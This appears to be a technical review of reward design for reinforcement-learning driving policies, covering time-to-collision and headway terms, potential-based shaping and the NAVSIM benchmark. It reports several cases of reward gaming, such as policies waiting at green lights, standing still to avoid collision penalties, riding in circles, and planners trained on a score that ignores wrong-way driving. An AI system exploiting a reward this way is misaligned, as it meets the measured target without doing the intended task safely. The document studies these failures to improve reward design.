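The minimum TTC was below 5 s in nearly 35 per cent of the human events and about 8 per cent of the policy's. The human figure is compatible with the 7 s threshold because that threshold refers to all TTC values, not just the lowest in each event. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the policy drives much more safely than people do.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison uses the quantity they rewarded. Training penalised every TTC below 7 s, so successful training would reduce the number of minima below 5 s whether or not the policy became safer. The efficiency and comfort comparisons have the same weakness. The policy kept its headway between 1 and 2 s, while human headways ranged from 0 to 6 s, and its jerk stayed within ±5 m/s³, compared with ±10 m/s³ for people. Zhu and colleagues also selected the version of the policy that earned the most reward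 on the test events, so those events were not a fully independent check. They do not report the number of collisions.

The headways in these results are better evidence of safety than the TTCs. Some human drivers followed at headways of less than one second, but the policy never did. In one randomly chosen event, the human driver left a very small gap, while the policy kept about 10 m. That distance gives the follower room if the leader brakes, which a long TTC alone does not guarantee.

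Errors in the recordings may also exaggerate the difference in TTC. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, point out that NGSIM speeds are calculated from differences between successive positions, which magnifies small position errors. By their formula, a typical position error of 10 cm becomes a speed error of 0.7 m/s at ten frames per second. A car 10 m behind its leader and closing at 1.3 m/s has a TTC of 7.7 s, but that speed error could reduce the reading to 5 s. Taking the minimum of 150 or more readings tends to select the ones that errors have lowered most.

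The simulated follower moves smoothly, so these errors should affect its minima less than the human drivers' minima. Zhu and colleagues used a higher-quality reconstruction of the data, and it is unclear how much error remains in the 35 per cent figure.

### Five metres behind at equal speed

The TTC term is zero, its best possible value, whenever the gap is not closing, however small the gap. This includes the earlier example of two cars 5 m apart at 30 m/s. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does the same one second later, they collide about 1.3 s after the leader starts braking, at a relative speed of 6 m/s (22 km/h).

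The policy trained by Zhu and colleagues can react faster than this, but it cannot brake harder than 3 m/s². Even if it braked fully at the same instant as the leader, the cars would collide after 1.8 s at 5.5 m/s.

In the example with the one-second delay, the TTC term becomes negative about a tenth of a second after the leader starts braking. By impact, the penalties total about 29 points, as much as the policy earns in 4.4 s of following at the most rewarded headway.

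The policy could in principle learn from these later penalties not to follow so closely, but the effect would be weak if leaders rarely brake hard. With one emergency stop per hour of close following, 29 points of penalty would average less than 0.001 points per step over 36,000 steps.

The recordings probably contained few or no such stops. Zhu and colleagues set the limit of 3 m/s² from the accelerations they observed among followers, and the leaders belonged to the same traffic. If a leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the policy copies it one step later, the closing speed is 0.3 m/s. At a gap of 5 m, TTC is almost 17 s, well above the threshold. In this simulation, a policy could therefore drive 5 m behind its leader at high speed with almost no TTC penalty, because it reacts almost instantly and leaders rarely or never make emergency stops.

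Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* that real-world recordings generally lack critical situations that call for maximum braking. They warn that policies trained only on these recordings may perform poorly when such situations arise.

### Closing in while TTC stays at seven seconds

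A policy can also reach the position 5 m behind its leader without a TTC penalty on the way. Suppose the leader drives at a steady 30 m/s and the follower is 35 m behind at 35 m/s. TTC is exactly 7 s, and log(7/7) is zero. If the follower slows so that its closing speed is always one seventh of the gap per second, TTC remains at 7 s. Honeybees land in the same way when they hold the expansion rate of the image constant. The gap after t seconds is

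gap = 35 e^(−t/7)

and it reaches 5 m after 7 × ln 7 = 13.6 s. The follower never brakes harder than about 0.7 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. At the end, it is closing at only 0.7 m/s. TTC has not changed during the approach, while the time gap has fallen from 1 s to 0.16 s.

### How the headway term protects the car

The headway term does respond to this approach. The table gives both terms in several states, using the time gap as the headway. If the headway also includes the leading vehicle's length, taken as 5 m, the headway term is still below 0.01 in the two states with a 5 m gap.

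| Follower and leader | Time gap | TTC | Headway term | TTC term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 30 m/s, gap 38 m | 1.26 s | infinite | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Both at 30 m/s, gap 5 m | 0.17 s | infinite | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 35 and 30 m/s, gap 35 m | 1.00 s | 7 s | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 30.7 and 30 m/s, gap 5 m | 0.16 s | 7 s | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 20 and 5 m/s, gap 25 m | 1.25 s | 1.7 s | 0.66 | −1.44 | −0.78 |

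Zhu and colleagues classify headway under efficiency, because shorter headways let a road carry more traffic. Yet the headway term in their reward is what discourages a policy from following at 5 m. Shortening the gap from 38 m to 5 m lowers the reward by 0.66 points per step, as much as driving with a TTC of 3.6 s does, but leaves the TTC term unchanged.

The trained policy earned about 0.64 points per step. Nearly all of this came from headway, with the TTC and jerk terms close to zero. A TTC term near zero means that the policy mostly avoided short TTCs, but the headway term may have been largely responsible for that too. Suppose a follower keeps its time gap at exactly h seconds. At speed v the gap is hv, and if the follower slows at a rate b, the gap shrinks at a rate of hb. Therefore

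TTC = hv / (hb) = v / b

At 15 m/s, a follower braking at 2 m/s² has a TTC of 7.5 s, which is above the threshold. The time gap h cancels out, so a car following at 1.26 s has the same TTC as one following at 0.2 s, although only the first has room for a human reaction time. A policy trained on the headway term alone might therefore have achieved much of the fall from 35 to 8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues do not report training one, so the contribution of each term is unknown.

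The headway term covers a danger that the TTC term misses, but the TTC term is still useful, as the last row of the table shows. A car at 20 m/s is 25 m behind a leader at 5 m/s. Its time gap earns the highest headway reward, even though avoiding a collision would require braking at 4.5 m/s², more than this policy can apply. The time gap does not depend on the leader's speed, so only the TTC term warns of the danger here.

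Even the two together do not make the most rewarded state safe at every speed. At 30 m/s and a gap of 38 m, the policy receives the full 0.66 points. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 75 m. The policy, limited to 3 m/s², needs 150 m and hits the stationary leader at about 15 m/s, even if it reacts at once. Below about 15 m/s, the same headway leaves enough room. The recorded traffic was congested, so high speeds matter less there than on an open motorway. A car that could also brake at 6 m/s² would stop in time from 30 m/s, even with a one-second delay. Measures used in adaptive cruise control take a car's braking ability into account.

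The protection also depends on how the recorded drivers behaved. The headway reward peaks at 1.26 s because that is the most common headway on the fitted curve, so the same method would have rewarded tailgating if it had been normal on that freeway.

Whether a policy exploits situations that the TTC term fails to penalize depends on the rest of the reward. With only the TTC and jerk terms, a steady distance of 5 m scores the same as one of 500 m, so the policy has no reason to prefer the dangerous one. A reward for speed or progress adds a reason, because a follower that closes from 35 m to 5 m gains 30 m of road relative to its leader and would have to give that up to restore a safe distance.

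### The same design in 2025 and 2026

Kumar and colleagues describe car-following research as using TTC for safety, time headway for efficiency and jerk for comfort, as the 2019 reward does. They criticise the lognormal headway reward for applying the same desired headway at all speeds, and point out that time headway increases rapidly as a car approaches a standstill. At 0.5 m/s in a queue, a sensible gap of 3 m is a headway of 6 s. The 2019 formula gives almost no reward for that headway, and its reward at that speed is highest for a gap of 63 cm.

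Kumar and colleagues therefore use a desired distance that depends on speed. They add simulated leaders to the recorded ones, and their policies successfully handled the critical situations used to test them. The system also uses action masking, which removes some of the policy's available actions to avoid collisions, so the test results are evidence for the whole system and do not isolate the effect of the reward.

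The design also appears in more complex tasks, sometimes without a headway term. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) trains several cars at once to merge from a slip road. Its safety term is −1 for a collision and −e^(−TTC) when TTC is at most 1.2 s, which gives −0.30 at the threshold and approaches −1 as TTC approaches zero. TTC is again infinite whenever the follower is no faster than the leader.

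The low threshold of 1.2 s leaves some dangerous approaches unpenalised that the 7 s threshold used in 2019 would penalise. The cars in *Z-Merge* can brake at up to 4.5 m/s². If the leader holds its speed, braking from a TTC of 1.2 s avoids contact only at closing speeds up to 10.8 m/s (39 km/h). A car closing faster than that can receive its first TTC penalty when it is already too late to avoid contact by braking. With a threshold of 7 s and braking at 3 m/s², the corresponding limit is 42 m/s.

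Ibork and colleagues penalise closeness to vehicles in the lane that a car wants to enter. When the distance D is 12 m or less, the penalty is −12/D. At 5 m this is −2.4, a larger penalty for that step than the −1 for a collision. The safety term has no comparable penalty for following closely in the car's own lane, so a car that follows 5 m behind its leader at the same speed receives no safety penalty for that distance. To drop back it would have to slow down, and the efficiency term favours speeds near the limit.

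*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) uses TTC to train a planner for cars and lorries from recorded driving, without a simulator. The planner proposes the next 3.2 s of movement. Its reward at each step is progress along the route multiplied by several factors, including one for TTC that varies between 0.5 and 3 s. A TTC below 0.95 s brings an additional penalty, and a collision gives the whole plan −5 points. The other factors cover the drivable area, lane position, direction, speed and comfort, but not following distance. TTC therefore does not reduce the reward when a car follows 5 m behind another at the same speed. A car could also close from 35 m to 5 m in 5.8 s with TTC held at 3 s, although this would take braking of up to 3.9 m/s².

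Training also keeps the planner close to the recorded human trajectories. If those drivers kept a reasonable distance, imitation would discourage tailgating, much as the headway curve fitted to human data did in 2019. Selim and colleagues evaluate each plan against the recorded motion of other vehicles. A plan can look good only because those vehicles were responding to a different manoeuvre, so a further constraint penalises combinations of plan and surrounding traffic that are implausible given the recordings.

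### What happens if the TTC term is made stronger

The most direct way to test a TTC term would be to change only its weight in the reward and count collisions in separate tests. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Selim and colleagues report such an experiment.

In their closest test of the TTC term, Selim and colleagues trained the same network on the same data by imitation alone and then with reward-driven training added. The average driving score rose from 68.2 to 70.1 on a set of difficult scenarios with reacting traffic, but fell from 92.0 to 90.7 on a random set with traffic that did not react. Because all the reward terms were added at once and the score measures overall driving, these figures don't show how the TTC term affected the number of collisions. The team also drove a full-size lorry on a snow-covered test track, but those trials provide only qualitative evidence.

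The car-following policy would suit the missing experiment because it is small and needs only a simple simulator. Researchers could train it with weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4 on the TTC term, test each version behind lead vehicles that brake harder than any in the recordings, then count the collisions and record the impact speeds.

The reward formula suggests that a higher weight would make the policy brake earlier for slow or stationary vehicles, where the TTC term is large. It would make little difference to the distance the policy keeps in steady traffic, because the term is zero there and stays zero when multiplied by four. A further set of runs could replace the headway term with a reward for speed. If the policies then followed much more closely while their minimum TTCs stayed long, this would confirm that TTC had stopped indicating how dangerous their driving was.

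## A driving policy that waits at green lights

A policy that drives in a city has to keep its distance, steer, obey traffic lights and follow a route, and designers usually add reward terms for each task. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained policies on a popular reward of this kind, and some learned to wait at green lights. The cause was a term that rewards the correct speed, but a TTC term can fail in the same way, because a policy can spend its time in situations where a good score is easy to get.

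### Why waiting earned reward

The reward comes from Roach, a driving policy that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues published in 2021. Hand-written rules calculate the speed, position and orientation the car should have at each moment, and the reward is higher the closer the car comes to these values. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stopped car receives the full speed reward at every step.

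In the CARLA simulator, traffic lights often stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. A car that waits at a green light loses some speed reward for a few seconds, then earns it in full again when the light turns red. Driving on would also earn speed reward, but with a risk of crashing. Jaeger and colleagues saw a policy waiting at green lights after roughly 2 million training steps.

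A rough calculation shows when waiting is the better choice. Think2Drive, a similar system that Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, uses the speed reward

1 − |speed − desired speed| / 7.5

with speeds in m/s. Suppose the desired speed on a clear road is 6 m/s, and the light is red for 40 s and green for 10 s. A car that never moves earns 1 point per step at red and 0.2 at green, an average of 0.84. A perfect driver earns 1 point per step, so driving well is still better. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for ever has an average return of 84 points. A policy that always drives at the desired speed, but crashes every 52 s on average and so ends the episode, has about the same return. Any policy that crashes more often does better by waiting, even if the crash itself carries no penalty.

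Waiting is therefore a local optimum, because small changes to the behaviour lower the return, although a very different behaviour would raise it. Many of the training runs eventually escaped it, but the finished policies still slowed down when approaching green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before the light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down increased the car's chance of catching the next red light.

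### Driving scores under the two rewards

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the Roach reward with one based on how much of the route the car completes. They tested the policies on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. A car that finishes the route but commits one infraction with a factor of 0.65 scores 65.

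Changing the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the training algorithm uses to calculate each update, had different effects under the two rewards. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

The policies that scored 2 got stuck in a different local optimum from waiting at green lights. On many routes, they did not drive at all. A stationary car correctly placed in its lane gets good position and orientation rewards and loses only the speed reward. By the end of training, the policies had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth the optimisation, making it harder to leave a local optimum.

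With the small batch, the Roach reward did better, presumably because its detailed guidance helps when each update uses little data. The difference between the best results, 34 and 38, is small compared with the variation between training runs. The main advantage of the CaRL reward is that it works with large batches, which make it practical to train on far more data. With 300 million steps and a mini-batch of 16,384, the driving score rose to 64. Jaeger and colleagues had also changed the policy's network and widened its view of the road, so this score should be compared with 31, the score of the same design after 10 million steps.

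The original Roach method scored 22, and the final CaRL policy had 85 per cent fewer collisions with vehicles. That improvement came from 30 times as much training data and the wider view as well as the new reward. PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner, scored higher still at 73, but it receives information about upcoming hazards that a real car would not have.

### A reward for completing the route

At each step, the CaRL reward is

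r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. The factors p₁, p₂ and so on are soft penalties for faults such as speeding. They range from 0 to 1 and equal 1 when the car commits no fault. A collision, a red-light violation or another major infraction ends the episode, so the car receives no further reward. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and red-light violations, and is 0 otherwise.

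Jaeger and colleagues limited the total reward for each route to 100 points. A car earns nothing while it waits at a green light, and discounting reduces the value of the points it collects later.

They also specified what the policy should achieve but not how. The Roach reward relies on a route planner that changes lanes at fixed places, and the episode ends if the car strays 3.5 m from the planned lane. On multi-lane roads, policies trained this way had to stop at those places and wait for a gap, but often they didn't stop and they hit another car.

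The last principle is that the behaviour with the highest reward should also score highest on the benchmark. A car that completes the route without any infraction gets the maximum of both.

The collision penalty T is small so that a beginner does better by driving and crashing than by never starting. On a 1 km training route, one point corresponds to 10 m of progress, so even a car that crashes after 11 m scores higher than one that stays still. However, T is the same for a scraped bumper and a struck pedestrian, although the goal is to make collisions both rare and mild. In the rebuilt Think2Drive reward, the penalty for a collision grows with the car's speed.

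### TTC as a factor and as a separate reward

TTC is one of the soft penalties. The simulator projects all road users forward for one second at constant speed, at 0.2 s intervals. If the car's outline overlaps another in this forecast, the TTC factor drops from 1 to 0.5. In CARLA, it stays at 0.5 for the next 500 steps, or 50 s. A car driving at 10 m/s on a 1 km route would lose 25 points in that time.

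The factor multiplies progress, so a stationary car gets no reward, however long its TTC. If long TTC were rewarded separately, a policy could collect that reward by parking.

Using TTC as a multiplier does not change what it measures. A car 5 m behind another at the same speed never overlaps it in the forecast, so the factor stays at 1. The CaRL reward has no other term for following distance, so only the loss from a collision discourages tailgating. The policy can learn more from that loss here than in the recorded motorway traffic of Zhu and colleagues, because the training routes contain up to ten staged hazards per kilometre.

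One second is also a late warning. A car closing at 20 m/s on a vehicle moving at a steady speed must then brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is about the limit of tyres on a dry road.

Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version for the nuPlan simulator in which TTC is a separate reward. The simulator starts from recorded traffic situations and runs each for 15 s. Its score combines progress, TTC, speed-limit compliance and comfort with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2, and collisions reduce the score separately. The reward in this version adds the four terms with the same weights, so a stationary car can earn the full TTC, speed and comfort rewards, which make up 11/16 of the total weight.

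In nuPlan this did little harm, because the car starts at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. In CARLA, preliminary experiments with the same reward led to worse driving, and Jaeger and colleagues do not recommend the reward in general.

The nuPlan results nearly provide the comparison that was missing for car following. All scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher collision score means fewer collisions that were the car's fault.

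| Traffic | Measure | TTC as a factor | TTC as a separate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Overall score | 91.3 | 93.9 |
| Replayed | TTC score | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Replayed | Collision score | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| Reacting | Overall score | 90.6 | 93.1 |
| Reacting | TTC score | 92.3 | 93.3 |
| Reacting | Collision score | 97.1 | 97.1 |

The TTC score improved in both kinds of traffic, but the collision score hardly changed. This would be expected if the policy had improved its TTC score without becoming safer, but it doesn't prove that. The second version had twice as much training, and Jaeger and colleagues also changed the speed and comfort terms. The collision scores were already close to their maximum, so they had little room to improve.

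### Policies that hardly move

If a reward contains only a penalty for collisions, the highest possible return is zero, and a parked car gets it as long as nobody drives into it. Standing still is therefore a global optimum. A designer can discover this before training by comparing the returns of a parked car and a competent driver.

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trained two such policies in CARLA as baselines for its own method. They averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered about 5 and 15 m per episode and never reached the destination. LORD, a method in the same comparison that penalises scenes for resembling a description of danger, averaged 0.17 km/h and also never arrived. A variant of LORD that also rewards speed averaged 18.9 km/h and succeeded in 67 per cent of trials, but its mean collision speed was 2.8 km/h, compared with 0.02 km/h for LORD.

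A low collision rate per episode can hide this failure. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It collided in 8 per cent of training episodes, compared with 19 per cent for their own method, but it travelled only 14 m per episode, compared with 1,347 m for theirs. Per kilometre, it had 131 collisions and their method had 1.6.

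Huang and colleagues conclude that the penalised policy barely moved. Yet they report that it averaged 15.2 km/h, a speed at which a car covers 14 m in just over three seconds. Some episodes may therefore have ended early because the car left its lane. Wasif and colleagues' results are clearer evidence that such policies stand still.

Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier system that did learn to drive with penalties only for collisions and leaving the road. Its training also included imitation of human drivers and used log replay, in which other cars will run into a stationary one. The same reward would have favoured standing still if the other cars had been able to stop.

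Stalling can also raise a score outside reinforcement learning. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a model that simulates road users whose driving style an engineer can adjust. Its speed score penalises movement, so slower driving scores higher. When they raised the speed setting in an early version, the score responded six times as strongly as in the final model, but 76 per cent of the simulated road users had stalled. The final model kept 95 per cent of the recorded speed.

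Lu and colleagues therefore report the share of stalled road users and the average speed alongside each score, including their safety score, which combines collisions, distance and TTC. Raising the setting for safety increased stalling by only 0.9 percentage points, and average speed stayed at 98 per cent of the recorded value. Stalling is therefore unlikely to explain the better safety score, though these measures would not reveal tailgating at normal speed.

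### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers add terms such as TTC partly because a collision penalty gives weak guidance. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known early failure of such reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a policy to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so the bicycle rode in circles.

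Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal, and it rides a circle 40 m across, far from the goal. On one half of the circle it gets about 40 m closer and earns 40 points. On the other half it moves the same distance away but loses no points. Each lap therefore earns 40 points, although the bicycle ends no closer to the goal than it started. If it lost one point for each metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing.

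Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation s a number, called its potential. When the policy moves from s to the next situation s′, add to the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever the potential, the policies that were best under the original reward remain best, and no others become best.

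The proof consists of adding up F over an episode that passes through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With the usual discounting, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets. After n steps, only two terms are left:

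γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point, and the policy cannot change that. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same argument applies from any situation, so the ranking of actions in each situation is also unchanged.

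If an episode ends after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) is not automatically zero. The designer must therefore set the potential to zero in every final situation, including a crash. Otherwise the policy could gain by choosing when and where the episode ends. With a final potential of 10 and γ at 0.99, an episode that ends after 100 steps gets 3.7 extra points, and one that ends after 500 steps gets 0.07. A car could then benefit from leaving its route early if that ended the episode.

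Ng and colleagues also proved that an added term without this form can make a worse policy optimal. Such a term may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know more about the task to rule out harm.

### Applying the rule to time-to-collision

A TTC term can fail in the same way as the bicycle reward. Suppose a policy earns one point for each second by which TTC rises and loses nothing when it falls. TTC can be infinite, so the designer caps it at 10 s. The policy's car follows a little over 20 m behind another and repeats the four moves in the table. For simplicity, each move counts as one step.

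| Move | Capped TTC | Reward for increases only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up until closing at 5 m/s, 20 m behind | 10 s to 4 s | 0 | −6.04 |
| Close to 10 m at the same speed | 4 s to 2 s | 0 | −2.02 |
| Brake until the gap stops closing | 2 s to 10 s | +8 | +7.90 |
| Drop back to the starting distance | 10 s to 10 s | 0 | −0.10 |

The policy earns 8 points per cycle under the reward for increases, and it can repeat the cycle indefinitely. A car that follows steadily earns nothing because its TTC never rises. Training would therefore favour a series of near misses over safe driving.

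The last column uses the capped TTC as the potential, with γ at 0.99. After discounting, the cycle's four rewards add up to −0.39. A car that follows steadily for four steps gets −0.10 at each, which comes to the same discounted total, so the cycle earns nothing extra.

If the designer left out the γ and rewarded the plain change in TTC, a policy that was already 10 m behind and closing could brake first and gain 8 points, then lose them two and three steps later. Discounting would make the later loss count slightly less, leaving a net gain of 0.18 points per cycle.

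The potential-based term also gives a crash and a safe arrival the same total, −10, because both start with a potential of 10 and end with a potential of zero. Only the timing differs. A car heading for a crash loses most of its points within a few steps, as its TTC falls, while a car that keeps a long TTC loses 0.10 points per step. This timing can help the policy learn sooner which actions lead towards a crash, but another term has to penalize the crash itself.

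Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why such a term affects only learning. Some algorithms store a Q-value for each action in each situation, an estimate of the return that will follow. Wiewiora proved that adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. A TTC potential thus works like an initial guess that short TTCs are bad, which the algorithm then corrects from experience. The proof covers algorithms that learn Q-values, and Jaeger and colleagues used a different type, but the result of Ng and colleagues holds for any algorithm that finds the best policy.

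### Where a preference for safety has to come from

Since a potential-based TTC term cannot change which policy is best, the rest of the reward has to determine how much risk is acceptable. The CaRL reward can be surprisingly lenient about risk. For example, a car driving at 10 m/s with most of a 1 km route ahead of it earns 0.1 points per step, so with γ at 0.99 its future progress is worth about 10 points. If it crashes, it loses those 10 points and receives a 1-point penalty.

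Suppose the car can either enter a junction immediately, with some risk of a crash, or wait one second and then enter safely. Waiting delays all later rewards by ten steps, which reduces their value from 10 to 9.04 points. Entering immediately has the higher expected return whenever the crash risk is below 8.7 per cent. A potential-based TTC term would shift both returns equally, so this threshold would not change.

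The TTC factor that Jaeger and colleagues use can change the decision because it is not potential-based. If entering the junction causes an overlap in the one-second forecast, the car's progress counts for only half for the next 50 s. Its future reward is then about 5 points instead of 10, so waiting is better even if no crash would occur. But if the forecast misses the danger, for instance because the other car is turning, the factor stays at 1 and a risk of up to 8.7 per cent is again worth taking.

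A designer could instead raise the collision penalty, T. To make the policy wait whenever the risk exceeds 0.1 per cent, T would have to be about 950 points. But a policy early in training that crashes on every route would then score far higher by standing still. To avoid this, the designer could start with a small penalty and increase it once the policy can drive.

Jaeger and colleagues had to change the main reward when they adapted CaRL to nuPlan. A car in nuPlan could finish its route before the 15-second episode ended, and after that it had nothing more to gain by avoiding a collision. The policies drove aggressively to make quick progress. Jaeger and colleagues therefore gave 60 of the 100 available points for completing the episode without a major infraction and 40 for progress.

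## Driving planners trained on the NAVSIM score

Unlike CARLA, where the streets and traffic are artificial, the *NAVSIM* benchmark (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) tests planners on recordings from real streets. A planner is a policy that chooses a path for the next few seconds and leaves the steering and pedals to a controller. Researchers first used the NAVSIM score to compare planners and soon began to train planners on it. TTC is one part of the score, so the results show how TTC behaves as part of a target that many groups optimise.

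### A four-second plan in recorded traffic

Each test starts from one recorded moment. The planner receives recent sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a list of positions for the next four seconds and cannot revise them later.

Ten times a second, a tracking controller then calculates the steering and acceleration needed to keep a simulated car close to the planned positions, and a simple model of vehicle motion determines where the car goes. The score depends directly on this simulated motion and only indirectly on the plan. Other traffic moves as it did in the recorded log.

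This makes tests repeatable and reduces the compute they need, but *BLUE* (2026), which reports results on both NAVSIM and CARLA, notes that NAVSIM does not model long-term interaction or errors that build up as a car keeps replanning.

Much recorded driving is so easy that it doesn't separate good planners from bad ones. On the unfiltered recordings, a baseline that simply kept the car's speed and heading constant scored 79 out of 100, compared with 91 for the human drivers. Dauner and colleagues therefore removed every scene in which the baseline scored above 80. They also removed scenes in which the human scored below 80, since these often contained faulty annotations. In the remaining scenes, the baseline scored 22 and the humans 95. About 103,000 of these scenes are for training and 12,000 for testing.

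### How NAVSIM calculates the score

The score for one plan is

NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

and the benchmark result is the average over all scenes. Papers give it either between 0 and 1 or as a percentage.

| Part | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 after hitting a road user, 0.5 after hitting a static object, otherwise 1 | multiplies the rest |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 | multiplies the rest |
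| EP, ego progress | 0 to 1 | weight 5 |
| TTC, time-to-collision | 0 or 1 | weight 5 |
| C, comfort | 0 or 1 | weight 2 |

Some collisions do not count as the car's fault. Replayed traffic cannot brake, so a vehicle that runs into the back of the car does not lower NC. Progress is the distance the car covers along its route divided by an estimate of how far it could safely have gone, capped at 1. The estimate comes from a rule-based planner that tries out many paths. Comfort requires quantities such as acceleration and jerk to stay within fixed limits.

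The TTC part starts at 1. At each 0.1-second simulation step, the scorer projects the car forward at its current speed and heading. If any projection leads to a collision within a threshold time, the TTC part becomes 0 for the whole plan. *Centaur* (2025), which adapts planners while they are driving, gives the threshold as one second.

Under these weights, a plan with full progress and a near-collision scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58, the same as a plan that leaves the car standing safely on a clear road, (0 + 5 + 2)/12. The CaRL reward avoids this because it multiplies progress by its TTC term.

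### Differences that a pass-or-fail TTC hides

A pass-or-fail version of TTC loses most of the graded warning that makes it useful in a reward. A plan that comes within 0.1 s of a collision gets the same result as one that comes within 0.9 s, so a planner gets no credit for improving from the first to the second. A plan with one bad step also gets the same result as one with forty.

NAVSIM also scores all values above the threshold equally. A car following 5 m behind another at a steady 30 m/s passes unless the recorded leader brakes hard enough within the four seconds. NAVSIM does not score following distance separately. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) did measure it when labelling nearly 30,000 clips from the same recordings by driving style. One sign of an aggressive driver was spending a large share of the clip unsafely close to the car ahead.

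The TTC check can also miss danger just beyond the end of the plan. Suppose a car is driving round a gentle bend at 15 m/s towards a stationary queue 76 m ahead. If it keeps its speed for four seconds, it covers 60 m and ends 16 m from the queue. TTC is then 1.07 s, so the plan passes, although the car would now have to brake at 7 m/s² to stop in time. A second plan, which brakes at a steady 1.5 m/s² from the start, covers 48 m and also passes, but it leaves the car 28 m from the queue.

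If the rule-based planner's estimate of safe progress is 60 m, the plan without braking scores 1.00 and the careful one 0.92. If the estimate is 48 m or less, they tie. The careful plan never scores higher, so NAVSIM gives the planner no incentive to choose it. The plan without braking need not end in a crash, because a car that replans every half second would have several chances to brake before the four seconds were over.

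Scene filtering also affects the TTC part of the score. Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8, and a driver who fails TTC can score at most 0.58. The human driver therefore passed TTC in every remaining scene and had no near-collisions by this definition, so a planner trained on NAVSIM sees few of the situations in which TTC would be most informative.

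### How the benchmark became a reward

The first NAVSIM competition, in 2024, drew 463 entries from 143 teams. The winner, Hydra-MDP, used a neural network to predict how each of many candidate paths would do on the separate parts of the score. It combined these predictions with a measure of how closely each path resembled human driving, then chose the path with the best combined result. It scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser, an established planner that imitates human drivers.

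Its successor, *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), reports that the parts of the NAVSIM score do not cover everything a driver has to decide and could lead to unsafe behaviour. It adds traffic lights, lane keeping and a stricter comfort measure to what the network learns. The original score has no part for traffic lights, so a plan that runs a red light loses no points unless it causes a collision or a short TTC.

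Later planners use the score directly as a reward. The planner usually learns to imitate human drivers first. It then proposes several paths for a recorded scene, the scorer simulates each one, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring paths more likely. Because the recorded traffic is replayed and each plan lasts only four seconds, a team can do this for thousands of scenes without generating new camera images.

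Even without such training, a team can fit its planner to the score by choosing which version to publish. In *S2Planner*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a score of 88.03 but call it exploratory because they selected that version of the planner by its result on the test scenes.

### Wrong-way driving at no cost

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how training on the score affects the driving itself. It divides scoring into four stages. The controller turns the plan into motion (execution). The scorer then calculates quantities such as jerk from that motion (measurement), converts each quantity into a value between 0 and 1 (subscore), and combines these values (aggregation). A difference between two plans affects the score only if every stage preserves it.

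NAVSIM calculates whether a car drives in the correct direction for its lane but gives the result a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the score. To test the effect of this, Zhu, Qu and colleagues took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m without changing the speeds. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths in which both avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical TTC and comfort results.

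The shifted paths travelled 8.80 m against the direction of traffic on average. Their mean score differed from the correct paths' by 0.000019. In a recalculation that gave direction a weight of 5, the same as TTC, the wrong-way paths scored 0.278 lower. When direction multiplied the rest of the score, they scored 0.797 lower.

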